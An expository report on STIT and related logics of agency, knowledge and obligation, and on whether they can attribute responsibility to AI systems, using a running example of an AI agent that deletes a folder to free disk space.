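# Logics of agency and intention, and whether they can attribute responsibility to AI systems

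## What a judgement of responsibility requires

Logics of agency and intention are formal languages for describing what an agent does and what it knows and wants when it acts. Philosophers devised some to analyse ordinary talk about action, and computer scientists devised others to specify how software should choose. STIT logic (short for "seeing to it that") treats an action as a choice that narrows the ways the future can go. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) logics treat an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions as separate states, each with its own rules. Extensions of STIT add knowledge and obligation, so one formula can express that an agent knowingly did something it ought not to have done.

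Such a formula resembles a finding of responsibility, and some logicians hope to use it as one. *Responsible Intelligent Systems* (Broersen 2014) proposed a formal framework for automatically checking responsibility, liability and risk in intelligent systems. This work, known as the REINS project (2014), was motivated by a concern that people who hand decisions to trading programs, pacemakers and self-driving cars will lose track of their own legal and moral liabilities. It started from the position that only human operators and designers can ultimately be responsible for what an autonomous system does. On that view, a formal classification of a program's act is evidence for a judgement about people. *Responsibility of AI Systems* distinguishes the question of which part of a system is responsible for an outcome from the question of how to use AI responsibly. The logics address responsibility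 for outcomes.

### One deletion, four questions

A company asks its AI agent to free disk space. The agent can delete a folder, or it can archive the folder, which keeps the data but frees no space. A separate backup program either copies the folder or skips it. The data disappear only if the agent deletes the folder and the backup program skips it.

| | Backup program copies the folder | Backup program skips the folder |
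|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | Space freed, data survive | Space freed, data gone |
| Agent archives | No space freed, data survive | No space freed, data survive |

Two variants omit the backup program. In variant A, deletion therefore always destroys the data. In variant B, the agent cannot tell whether the folder is the only copy or a duplicate of one stored elsewhere.

Suppose the data are gone and a manager concludes that "the agent lost the data". The manager may mean that the agent brought about the loss. In variant A, this is plainly true if the agent deleted the folder. It is less clear in the original case, because the data could have survived the deletion, and the loss also required an omission by the backup program. The manager may also mean that the agent knew what it was doing. In variant B it did not, even if the folder turns out to have been the only copy. The manager may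 mean that the agent intended to destroy the data, but nothing in the story so far supports this, because the task was to free space and a surviving copy on another machine would not have interfered with it. Finally, the manager may mean that the agent ought to have acted otherwise. That depends on the company's rules, and on whether, under those rules, what an agent ought to do depends on the facts or on what it could know at the time.

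### Causal, informational and motivational responsibility

Broersen's classification of responsibility covers the questions about action, knowledge and intention. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) defines an agent as causally responsible for a state of affairs if it is the "material author" of that state of affairs. The agent is informationally responsible if it also acted knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it acted both knowingly and intentionally. An agent that deletes the only copy in variant B is only causally responsible for the loss. In variant A, an agent that knows there is no backup is also informationally responsible.

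Requiring knowledge for motivational responsibility is a choice of definition, and the same researchers once chose differently. In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) paired each category with a question: who is the material author, did the author act consciously, and did the author act intentionally? Their formal definition allowed an agent to be motivationally responsible for a result it intended and brought about without knowing it had succeeded. The 2023 definition excludes that agent because it lacks knowledge. Both versions apply each category to omissions as well as contributions, so an agent can be responsible for an outcome it merely allowed.

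None of the three categories refers to what an agent ought to do, but blame depends on it. Ramírez Abarca defines responsibility as a relation between an agent and a state of affairs that holds when the agent's involvement warrants blame or praise under a given normative system, meaning a body of rules or values. If the agent ought to have brought something about, doing so earns praise and refraining earns blame. If there is no obligation either way, the agent can bring about the result without earning either. The verdict therefore depends on the rules. For example, deleting client records is blameworthy if company policy requires keeping them for seven years, but it could be praiseworthy if a privacy rule requires erasing them, even if the agent's choice, knowledge and intention are the same. Someone has to supply the normative system before formal analysis can be used to derive what follows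 from it.

Responsibility can also be backward-looking or forward-looking. A judge in a murder trial who wants to find out who did the killing is asking about backward-looking responsibility, which concerns an outcome that has already occurred. A student who has to hand in an essay by Friday has a forward-looking responsibility, a duty to bring something about. In the disk example, "the agent is responsible for the client files" is forward-looking when the company assigns the task on Monday, and "the agent is responsible for the loss" is backward-looking when an investigator says it on Friday. Ramírez Abarca formalises only the backward-looking kind. The two kinds are still connected, because blame is usually based on an unfulfilled duty.

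### The law's states of mind

Criminal law has the most carefully worked-out vocabulary for what an agent had in mind, and Broersen's categories grew out of an analysis of it. Most legal systems require a guilty act (*actus reus*) together with a guilty mind (*mens rea*), as Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, explains. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recognises four guilty states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* describes it as an appeal to legislatures to drop vague terms such as "maliciously" and use these four instead, and New Jersey has enacted them in nearly the Code's words, as Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022) shows. For the result of a person's conduct, the definitions in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* selection come to this:

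- A person acts purposely when causing the result is that person's "conscious object".
- A person acts knowingly when aware that the conduct is "practically certain" to cause the result.
- A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.
- A person acts negligently by failing to notice such a risk when they should have noticed it, where the failure departs grossly from a reasonable person's care.

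A human administrator in the agent's place who deletes the folder in variant A to get rid of incriminating records destroys the data purposely. One who deletes it to free up space, aware that no backup exists, destroys the data knowingly. In variant B, an administrator who thinks "this may be the only copy" and deletes the folder anyway is reckless, provided the risk was substantial and nothing justified taking it. An administrator who never thought of that possibility is at most negligent.

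The four states of mind run from most to least culpable, and proof of a worse one always satisfies a requirement for a milder one. Where a statute names no state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so negligence is enough only when the statute specifies it. Offences of absolute liability require no state of mind at all. Broersen reads the scale as a scale of excuses. For example, "I had no bad intentions" is a defence to an offence that requires purpose, but not to one that requires only knowledge.

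The law's scale matches the three categories of responsibility only loosely. Informational responsibility corresponds roughly to acting knowingly, and purely causal responsibility is enough for guilt only under absolute liability. Recklessness and negligence have no category of their own. A reckless person is aware of a risk without knowing that the harm will follow, and negligence concerns what a person should have noticed, which brings a norm into the description of the person's mind. Purpose also fits badly. A gunman who fires from a great distance, hoping to kill but expecting to miss, acts purposely under the Code if the shot kills, but he lacks motivational responsibility as Ramírez Abarca defines it because he did not know that it would. Broersen's 2009 logic left purpose out because it contained no goals or intentions.

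Lawyers also distinguish direct from oblique intent. A person directly intends their end and their means to it, and obliquely intends any side effect they foresee as practically certain. In an example from LawShelf, a legal education site, Wilma bombs an airliner to kill two passengers, and the explosion kills all one hundred people on board. She killed the two intentionally and the other ninety-eight knowingly, because she was aware that the others would die but did not act in order to kill them. In the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely", so oblique intent falls under knowledge.

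The administrator who deletes the folder to free space in variant A is in the same position as Wilma with respect to the ninety-eight. Removing the data from this disk is the means. The complete loss of the data is a side effect, since the plan would have worked equally well if a copy existed elsewhere. The administrator who wants to destroy the records needs that loss, and would fail if a copy survived. Both administrators type the same command, so a log of commands alone is not enough to tell them apart.

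### Necessity, knowledge and obligation as operators

To make such distinctions precise, the logics use possible-worlds semantics. A possible world is a complete way things might be, at which every sentence under discussion is either true or false. An operator is a symbol that turns one sentence into another. For example, □φ means "necessarily φ", Kφ means "the agent knows that φ", and Oφ means "it is obligatory that φ". Unlike "not" and "and", these operators have no truth table. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, but only the first is necessarily true. The actual truth of φ does not determine the truth of □φ, which also depends on whether φ is true in other worlds.

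An accessibility relation R specifies which worlds to look at. The general clause is:

□φ is true at world w if and only if φ is true at every world w′ such that wRw′.

The companion operator ◇φ, "possibly φ", is true at w when φ is true at one or more of those worlds. The same clause defines knowledge or obligation, depending on what R means.

For knowledge, R connects worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can hear a hen that always clucks. A dog that never barks may also be there. She cannot distinguish the world with only a hen from the world with a hen and a dog. Both worlds contain a hen, so she knows the hen is there, but only one contains a dog, so she does not know whether a dog is there. Similarly, the agent in Variant B cannot distinguish the world where the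 folder is the only copy from the world where it is a duplicate. It knows that the folder exists, but not whether deleting it would destroy the data or be harmless. Because no agent can distinguish a world from itself, R always connects the actual world to itself, so whatever an agent knows is true.

This notion of knowledge is stricter than the law's. Under the Code, a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not exist. An administrator who thought it ninety-five per cent likely that the folder was the only copy could therefore count as knowing it in law. In the logic, the administrator does not know it if there is a duplicate in even one world they cannot distinguish from the actual one, however improbable that world is.

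For obligation, R relates each world to the worlds that are acceptable by its standards, which are those where everything obligatory in the first world is true. Oφ is true in a world when φ is true in all the worlds acceptable by its standards. Standard deontic logic, the benchmark logic of obligation, assumes that every world has at least one acceptable alternative, so φ and its negation cannot both be obligatory. It does not assume that the actual world is acceptable, so Oφ does not imply φ. This is correct, because agents sometimes break their obligations.

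All of these operators are closed under logical consequence, meaning that if ψ follows logically from φ, then □φ implies □ψ, and likewise for K and O. This is because ψ is true wherever φ is, so if φ is true in every accessible world, ψ is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) derives the same result from axioms. If "φ implies ψ" is a theorem, a rule of the system makes O(φ → ψ) a theorem, and the distribution axiom, O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ), then gives Oφ → Oψ.

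Closure causes no problems for necessity, but it does almost everywhere else. An agent whose knowledge is closed in this way knows every truth of logic and every consequence of what it knows, however long the proof. Logicians call this idealisation logical omniscience. If obligation is closed too, an agent that ought to archive a folder also ought to archive or delete it. Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, discusses the Good Samaritan paradox, which depends on the step from O(p ∧ q) to Oq. If it ought to be the case that the agent has destroyed the data and reports having done so, then it ought to be the case that the agent has destroyed the data.

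Intention may be the worst affected. If an intention operator is closed under everything the agent knows to follow from its plan, the agent intends every side effect it foresees. Wilma would intend all one hundred deaths, and there would be no distinction between direct and oblique intent. A logic of intention meant to support judgements of responsibility has to block the inference from foreseeing a side effect to intending it.

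### Where a trained system keeps its intentions

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing which situations the agent could not tell apart and what it was aiming at. Some programs store this information. A programmer who builds the disk agent on the BDI model gives it a list of beliefs ("no backup exists"), a list of goals ("free 50 gigabytes") and a record of the plan it has adopted ("delete the folder"). After the loss, an investigator can read this record. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) notes that the intentions of BDI agents in general can be read from their code, but that intentions are not explicitly present in agents produced by machine learning.

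A neural network consists of numerical weights, which training has adjusted until the outputs score well. Given the request and a listing of the disk, it computes the next command. None of the weights is labelled "goal" or "belief". Cano Córdoba and colleagues hold that agents built this way still plan implicitly. They use "intention" only for the state of the world that an agent plans towards. They want to separate intended harm from negligent design and accident, and think it plausible that the law should hold a manufacturer to a higher standard if its agent harms intentionally.

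Training makes some of the four questions about the lost folder harder to answer than others. Whether the agent brought about the loss depends mainly on the options it had and on what the backup program did, and investigators can often establish both from logs. The company's rules exist independently of the network. Knowledge is harder to establish, because even if the text the agent received included the message "no backup configured", that does not prove the network used it. Intention is harder still. An agent that runs on a language model may print a reason before it acts, such as "removing old files to free space", but that sentence is another output of the same network, and an investigator would still have to show that the deletion depended on it.

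## How STIT logic defines seeing to it that something happens

STIT logic defines the first thing the manager may have meant, that the agent brought about the loss. For any agent a and any sentence φ, the sentence [a]φ, read "a sees to it that φ", is true when a's present choice guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. The definition leaves out what the agent knows or wants and how the result comes about.

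### From Chellas to Horty

The idea that doing something amounts to making something the case dates from around 1100. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, found it in Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote that whoever does anything either makes something so or makes something not so. Twentieth-century logicians returned to it through law and ethics, where they needed a notation for actions to analyse what people ought to do. In 1957 Stig Kanger put "ought" in front of "Y sees to it that", but he did not explain what "sees to it that" meant.

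Brian Chellas gave "sees to it that" its first explicit semantics in 1969, in a study of imperatives. On his account, an agent sees to it that φ if φ is true at every world under the agent's control. This has the same form as the clause for □, with control as the accessibility relation. Other logicians proposed similar systems in the 1970s, but Belnap thought none of them made clear which worlds the relations picked out. In 1974 Lennart Åqvist offered a more intuitive picture, the branching tree that game theorists use to draw the possible courses of a game. By 1986 Franz von Kutschera had assembled nearly all the parts of the present theory. Belnap and Michael Perloff argued in 1988 that "sees to it that" is the standard form of any sentence about agency. John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) built on this work a theory of obligation in which what an agent ought to do depends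 on how the actions open to it compare.

The main rival was Donald Davidson's view that actions are events. Belnap objected that it accounts for "Jones buttered the toast" but gives little help with "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "Jones, butter the toast!", partly because events, unlike sentences, have no negations. He and Perloff held that orders, obligations and claims about what someone could have done must all take a sentence about agency as their object. If they are right, we must explain what it is for the disk agent to see to something before we can explain what it ought to have done.

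### Moments, histories and choice cells

A STIT model starts from a set of moments ordered by "earlier than" into a tree. The tree branches only towards the future, so each moment has a single past and may have many futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. Write H(m) for the set of histories that pass through moment m. "The data will be gone by morning" can be true on one history through m and false on another, so sentences are true or false at an index m/h, which pairs the moment with one of its histories. A sentence is settled at a moment when it is true on all of them:

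□φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in H(m).

At each moment m, each agent's choices form a partition of H(m), dividing the histories into non-empty cells so that every history belongs to exactly one cell. By acting, the agent confines the future to one cell. Which history in that cell comes about depends on other agents and on chance. If the partition has only one cell, the agent has no real choice. Belnap suggested that this describes people when they are asleep, and perhaps most people most of the time.

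In the disk example, let m be the moment when the agent and the backup program both act, and suppose nothing else affects the result. Four histories pass through m, one for each combination of actions. The agent's two choice cells, {(delete, copy), (delete, skip)} and {(archive, copy), (archive, skip)}, are the rows of the table in the previous section. The backup program's two cells are the columns.

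Choices have to satisfy two conditions. The first, called "no choice between undivided histories", is that if two histories still share a moment later than m, they belong to the same cell for every agent at m. Suppose the agent deletes a folder on Monday and an administrator decides on Tuesday whether to run a recovery tool. The two possible histories are the same until Tuesday, so no choice on Monday can select one and exclude the other. In *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, Rong and Ding (2025) express the same condition for time that passes in steps. If two histories are still identical at the next step, every agent must act the same way in both at the current step.

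The other condition, independence of agents, requires that for any selection of one available choice per agent, at least one history belongs to all the selected cells. Broersen and Meyer (2014), in *Action, Failure and Free Will Choice in Stit Logic*, call this the central axiom of the theory and take it to mean that one agent's choice cannot impair another's capacity to choose at the same time. The disk example satisfies the condition because all four combinations of choices are possible. A backup program that copied the folder whenever it detected a deletion command would violate it, since no history would contain both the deletion and a skipped backup. A modeller would have to place that program's step at a later moment or give the program no choice at all. The disk example assumes that its program has two choices and leaves open whether a deterministic program really has any.

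### Chellas, deliberative and achievement STIT

The simplest operator is the Chellas STIT, which this report writes as [a]φ:

The formula [a]φ, read "agent a sees to it that φ", is true at moment m on history h if and only if φ is true at m on every history h′ in the same choice cell as h, where the choice cells are those of agent a at m.

The operator is named after Chellas, although Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) point out in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that his own version did not include independence of agents. The definition separates what an agent's choice guarantees from what merely happens after it. However, it also implies that every agent sees to everything that is already settled. For example, the disk agent sees to it that two and two make four, because if φ is true on all histories through m, it is true on all those in a's cell.

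Deliberative STIT, which von Kutschera and Horty each devised, removes these cases by adding a second condition:

a deliberatively sees to it that φ if and only if [a]φ ∧ ¬□φ.

Agent a deliberatively sees to φ when a's choice guarantees φ and φ is false on some history through m, which means φ was avoidable. The word "deliberatively" is slightly misleading, because the agent need not act deliberately. This operator and [a] can each be defined from the other using □, since [a]φ is true exactly when a deliberatively sees to φ or φ is settled.

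The extra condition also blocks some of the unwanted inferences that closure under logical consequence produces. In Belnap's example, a person who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not see to it that there is an injured man, even though the first implies the second. Similarly, an agent that destroys client records does not see to it that there were client records to destroy. But the condition excludes only consequences that were already settled. The agent still sees to any side effect of its choice that could have been avoided, so deliberative STIT does not distinguish Wilma's two intended victims from the other ninety-eight.

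Both operators describe a choice at the moment when the agent makes it. An investigator on Friday who asks whether the agent lost the data on Monday needs to look back. By Friday the loss is settled, so no agent's Friday choice deliberatively sees to it. Belnap and Perloff's achievement STIT was designed for statements of this kind. It compares moments at the same clock time on different histories, and is true of φ at a moment when some earlier choice by the agent satisfies two conditions:

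- φ is true at that clock time on every history the earlier choice left open.
- There was a history through the earlier moment on which φ is not settled at that clock time.

If the agent deleted the only copy on Monday, then on Friday it has seen to it that the data are gone, and Belnap calls Monday's choice the witness.

Some achievements have no single witness because no one choice guaranteed the result. Belnap describes a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes and could have dropped out at any of an endless series of moments before the finish, none of them the last. To cover such cases, he allowed a whole chain of choices to serve as a witness. A program that deletes files one at a time, and could stop after each, is an easier case because its last command guarantees that the folder is empty. Belnap favoured achievement STIT, but later work has concentrated on the other two operators,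 as *Restricted Interpolation and Lack Thereof in Stit Logic* (2018) observes. Logicians can recover much of achievement STIT by combining the Chellas operator with operators for time.

### Who loses the data

At (delete, skip), the data will be gone. But in (delete, copy), the other history in the agent's choice cell, the data survive, so the agent's choice did not guarantee the loss, and the agent does not see to it. The backup program's cell also contains (archive, skip), where the data survive because the agent did not delete them, so the backup program does not see to the loss either.

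Together, they do. The choice cell of a group is the intersection of its members' cells, meaning the histories that remain possible once all of them have acted:

[G]φ is true at m/h if and only if φ is true at m/h′ for every h′ that lies in the same cell as h for every member of G.

For the agent and the backup program, the intersection at (delete, skip) contains only that history, on which the data are lost. The loss was also avoidable, so the pair deliberatively sees to it that the data are lost. The table gives the results for all four histories.

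| | Backup program copies the folder | Backup program skips the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes | Agent sees to it that space is free; backup program sees to it that the data survive | Agent sees to it that space is free; neither alone sees to the loss, but the two together do |
| Agent archives | Agent and backup program each see to it that the data survive | Agent alone sees to it that the data survive |

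In variant A there is no backup program, and the data are lost on every history on which the agent deletes the folder. The agent sees to the loss on its own, and does so deliberatively because it could have archived the folder instead. The result is the same in variant B if the folder turns out to be the only copy, because the agent's ignorance is irrelevant to all of these definitions.

If a group sees to something, every larger group that contains it does too, because adding a member can only shrink the intersection. For example, the agent, the backup program and an idle printer together see to the loss. The formula therefore does not show whose participation mattered, and it does not require the members to cooperate or even know about each other. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, objects that not every set of agents is a collective, just as not every combination of individual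 actions is a collective act. The formula also leaves open what each member answers for. At (delete, skip), the agent could have prevented the loss by archiving, but capturing that requires a different definition.

### Axioms for individual agents

The properties of choice cells can be written as axioms. Ming Xu found a set that yields exactly the valid formulas for individual agents in a language without operators for time, and Balbiani and colleagues later simplified it. Both □ and each [a] obey the principles of the modal system called S5:

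- [a](φ → ψ) → ([a]φ → [a]ψ)
- [a]φ → φ
- [a]φ → [a][a]φ
- ¬[a]φ → [a]¬[a]φ

The first principle is the distribution axiom. The second means that seeing to something implies success, so if an agent sees to it that the data are gone, they are gone. The last two hold because choices form a partition. What a cell guarantees is the same for every history in it, so the agent's choice also fixes what the agent does and does not see to.

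Two further axioms connect the operators. □φ → [a]φ makes every agent see to whatever is settled. Independence of agents becomes, for two different agents a and b:

(◇[a]φ ∧ ◇[b]ψ) → ◇([a]φ ∧ [b]ψ)

with corresponding axioms for larger numbers of agents. In the disk example, the agent can see to it that space is free and the backup program can see to it that the data survive, so there has to be a history on which both happen. This is (delete, copy).

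Two agents therefore can never have the power to guarantee opposite outcomes at the same moment. If a could guarantee φ and b could guarantee ¬φ, the axiom would imply a history on which both did, and φ would be both true and false on that history. Because the disk agent can guarantee that the data survive by archiving them, no other agent can guarantee at that moment that they are lost. If an intruder could wipe both the disk and the archive whatever the agent did, archiving would no longer guarantee that the data survive.

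Balbiani and colleagues derive that, with two or more agents, □φ is equivalent to [b][a]φ. This means that one agent can see to it, by a simultaneous choice, that another agent sees to it that φ only if φ was already settled. Suppose [b][a]φ is true, and take any history h′ through the moment. By independence, b's present cell overlaps with the cell of a that contains h′. On any history in the overlap, a sees to it that φ, so φ is true throughout that cell of a, including on h′. Since h′ was arbitrary, φ is true on every history. A manager therefore cannot make the agent delete the folder by a simultaneous choice. The manager can influence the agent only through an earlier choice, such as giving the instruction, that leaves the agent with fewer options when it chooses.

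### Refraining

Someone who does not see to a result has not necessarily refrained from seeing to it. In Belnap's example, nobody saw to it that the moon hung among the stars last night, but nobody refrained from doing so either, because it was in no one's power. He analyses refraining from seeing to φ as seeing to it that one does not see to φ. With the Chellas operator, this is equivalent to simply not seeing to φ, because by the last S5 principle an agent who does not see to φ also sees to it that they do not. With the deliberative operator, an agent refrains from seeing to φ if and only if they do not deliberatively see to φ but could have done so at that moment.

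In variant A, an agent that archives the folder refrains from destroying the data. In the original case, archiving the folder guarantees that the data survive, but it does not count as refraining from destroying them, because no choice open to the agent would have guaranteed the loss by itself.

Under this definition, an agent that deliberatively sees to φ could also have done otherwise, in the sense that it could have refrained. This is because φ is false on some history through the moment, and on that history the agent does not see to φ although it could have. But the agent may have been unable to guarantee that φ was false. At (delete, copy), the backup program sees to it that the data survive, but skipping the folder would only have put them at risk. Under achievement STIT, the agent may not even have been able to refrain. Belnap draws a tree in which the agent's other choice can lead,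 depending on nature, to a moment where the agent neither achieves the result nor counts as having refrained from it.

### Decidability and complexity

A company that writes rules for its agents in STIT logic may want a computer to check whether the rules are consistent. This is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a given formula is true at some index in some model. For STIT logic with individual agents and no operators for time, Balbiani and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete for one agent, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. For several agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, so even a machine that always guesses correctly needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case.

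Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* that satisfiability is undecidable when the logic has operators for arbitrary groups, meaning that no algorithm can determine in general whether a formula is satisfiable. They also proved that no finite set of axioms yields all the valid formulas. Their proof reduces satisfiability in S5³, a logic of three-dimensional structures already known to be undecidable, to satisfiability in group STIT. With three agents, fixing the choices of any two leaves only the third free to vary, so the agents behave like three coordinates, and group operators can express everything in S5³.

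Khaitovich notes that STIT has decidable fragments if few enough sets of agents count as groups. This restriction also fits his objection that many sets are not real collectives. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) studies a related logic into which STIT can be translated, and shows that the fragment corresponding to nested groups, where of any two groups one contains the other, is solvable with memory that grows only polynomially. Adding time is less of a problem for decidability than adding groups. Rong and Ding proved that a logic with operators for "next", "until", individual obligations and the group of all agents is decidable. They also cite a result that temporal STIT without the whole-group operator is 2-EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential.

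These results concern searching through all possible models. Evaluating a formula in one given finite model, such as the table above, is far easier because it only requires checking the histories in each cell. An investigator classifying a single incident faces this easier task, once somebody has decided which histories belong in the model.

### When guaranteeing is too much to ask

Most real actions can fail, and an agent whose action could have failed has not guaranteed its result. At (delete, skip) the agent does not see to the loss, even if the backup program skips folders 999 times out of 1,000. In Variant A the agent does see to the loss, but only because nothing can rescue the data. If the model includes a recovery tool that works once in a thousand attempts, deletion no longer guarantees the loss, and the agent does not see to it even on the histories where the tool fails. Similarly,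 a person who shoots and kills someone rarely sees to the death, because the shot could have failed to kill.

Broersen (2011), in *Modeling Attempt and Action Failure in Probabilistic stit Logic*, regards the assumption that choices always succeed as a shortcoming of stit theory and replaces it with probabilities. His example is a person who chooses to open a door, believing nobody is holding it shut. The action can fail because the person, who cannot be mistaken about their own choice, can be mistaken about other people's. In his logic, each agent assigns a probability to every choice available to every other agent, and nature can be one of these agents. The choices are independent, so the probability of a combination of choices is the product of their individual probabilities. An action's chance of bringing about φ is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that, together with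 that action, lead to φ. A new operator expresses that an agent sees to it that φ with a chance of at least c.

If the disk agent believes there is a 0.9 chance that the backup program will skip the folder, then by deleting the folder it sees to the loss with a chance of at least 0.9. If there are two separate backup programs, and the agent expects them to skip the folder with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the figure falls to 0.2. When c is 1, Broersen's operator is the same as his original one, so guaranteeing a result is the limiting case. But the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that underestimates a danger gets a lower figure than one that judges it correctly. The logic also does not determine how high c must be before someone should count as having brought about a harm.

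Broersen also defines attempts. An agent attempts φ when no other available choice has a higher chance of achieving φ and at least one has a lower chance. Buying a lottery ticket is therefore an attempt to win, however poor the odds, and the same choice can't be an attempt at both φ and ¬φ. The definition works less well for side effects. In the disk example, archiving has no chance of losing the data and deleting has some, even if the agent thinks it is only one in a hundred. Deletion therefore counts as an attempt to lose the data, although the agent may be relying on the backup program to preserve them. The definition only compares the chances of a result, which isn't enough to show that the agent was aiming at it.

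Considering probabilities does not settle which definition of responsibility is best, either. In *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, Streit shows that several existing STIT definitions match the non-probabilistic part of probabilistic ones. He can construct counterexamples to each non-probabilistic proposal, but concludes that the counterexamples do not show which is preferable.

### When guaranteeing is not enough

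An agent can also guarantee a result that its action did not produce. Suppose that in variant A the agent issues a command at ten o'clock to delete the folder at midnight, and nothing can cancel the command. At eleven the disk fails and destroys the data. On every history that the agent's choice left open, the data are gone by morning, and they could have survived if the agent had archived them elsewhere. So the agent deliberatively saw to it that the data would be gone by morning, although its deletion command never ran. The definition depends only on what is true at the end of each history, not on how the result came about. Streit makes the more general point that STIT logics cannot fully encode causal reasoning the way structural causal models can.

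STIT logic deliberately leaves out how an agent brings about a result. Belnap and Perloff, in *In the realm of agents*, say that they avoided treating actions as things and kept references to intention to a minimum. As a result, an agent that deletes one folder and an agent that reformats the whole disk can satisfy the same formula about the folder's loss. Bentzen (2010), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, added action types to STIT models, so that a formula can mention the kind of action as well as its result, and used them to reason about actions with double effects. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, also introduced types, chiefly to handle cases where an agent has the right action available but does not know which one it is.

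Other logicians doubt that action types are necessary. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, accept that Horty and Pacuit's semantics solves the three puzzles that motivated it, but object to its technical drawbacks and propose to do without types. *Doing without action types* (2020) discusses an agent who has to pick the queen of diamonds without knowing which card it is. She has the causal ability to pick it, expressed by the formula ◇[a]φ, because one of her choices guarantees success. But she lacks the ability to pick it knowingly, because there is no action that she knows will succeed. The paper shows that STIT with a knowledge operator can simulate the type-based analyses of this second ability.

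The dispute is mainly about how to represent knowledge, and neither side's proposal resolves the case of the failed disk. A type such as "scheduled deletion" identifies the command the agent gave at ten o'clock. Whether that command destroyed the data depends on what happened between ten and midnight, so we also need a test of causation.

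## Outcomes an agent could have prevented, and outcomes of several agents

Tests of causation usually ask what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The same question leads to a second kind of responsibility, which can apply even when nobody guaranteed the outcome. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In STIT notation, agent a is counterfactually responsible for φ when this formula is true:

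φ ∧ ◇[a]¬φ

Another name for this is passive responsibility, because the agent let φ happen. Active responsibility is responsibility for guaranteeing φ, which deliberative STIT expresses.

At (delete, skip), the data are gone. The agent could have archived the folder, and the backup program could have copied it. Either action would have guaranteed that the data survived, so both are passively responsible for the loss, but neither is actively responsible. In variant A, an agent that deletes the folder is both actively and passively responsible.

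### Preventing an outcome and guaranteeing it

In *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2023) distinguish the two kinds of responsibility with two games about parents and a crying baby. In both games, the mother and father each choose one of three actions at the same time. In the first game, one of the mother's actions would keep the baby quiet whatever the father did. She chooses another, which may or may not lead to crying, and the baby cries. She is counterfactually responsible, but she did not see to it that the baby cried. In the second game, the action she chooses makes the baby cry whatever the father does, and none of her other actions would have guaranteed quiet. She sees to it that the baby cries, but she is not counterfactually responsible.

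In their second example, from Joseph Halpern, changing a single number can change the verdict. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Who guaranteed the deaths | Who could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Neither company | Both companies |
| 80 kg | Company A | Company A |
| 50 kg | Both companies | Neither company |

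The 120-kilogram case has the same structure as (delete, skip). A firing squad resembles the 50-kilogram case, because each shooter guarantees the prisoner's death and none could have prevented it alone.

Naumov and Tao also proved that, when all agents move once and at the same time, counterfactual responsibility can be defined in terms of seeing to it, but seeing to it cannot be defined in terms of counterfactual responsibility. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ is true and the agent deliberatively sees to it that it does not deliberatively see to ¬φ. The second condition is Belnap's analysis of refraining, so an agent is counterfactually responsible for what happened if it refrained from preventing it.

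The definition covers many people. If an administrator could have unplugged the disk before the agent acted, the administrator is also passively responsible in a model that includes them. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether preventing the loss was their job.

### Taking turns

When agents act one after another, the order of their moves can determine who is responsible. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder. In 2014 the state's Governor could grant clemency only if a Board recommended it first. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because granting it would have freed him. If the Board rejects the petition, it is not counterfactually responsible, because the Governor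 could still have refused clemency if the Board had recommended it. If the Governor moved first, their positions would be reversed.

The data's survival in the disk example works the same way, since archiving or copying is enough to ensure it. Suppose the backup program moves first and skips the folder, and the agent, knowing this, archives it. Deleting the folder would have guaranteed the loss, so the agent is counterfactually responsible for the data's survival and may deserve credit. If the agent moves first and archives the folder, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the data's survival, because neither party could ever have guaranteed the loss. Responsibility for the loss does not depend on the order. Jiang and Naumov (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* that an agent that can prevent an outcome when everyone moves at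 once can still prevent it when they take turns.

"Seeing to it" also needs a new definition for games with turns. In achievement STIT, the agent who sees to a result is the one who removed the last chance of a different result. Shi objects with the example of a doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and on the seventh gives a cure that is certain to work. The doctor sees to the cure in the achievement sense, but deserves little praise, because the patient could have died at any time during the first six days. Shi therefore adds that the agent must have been able to guarantee the result from the start and kept that ability throughout.

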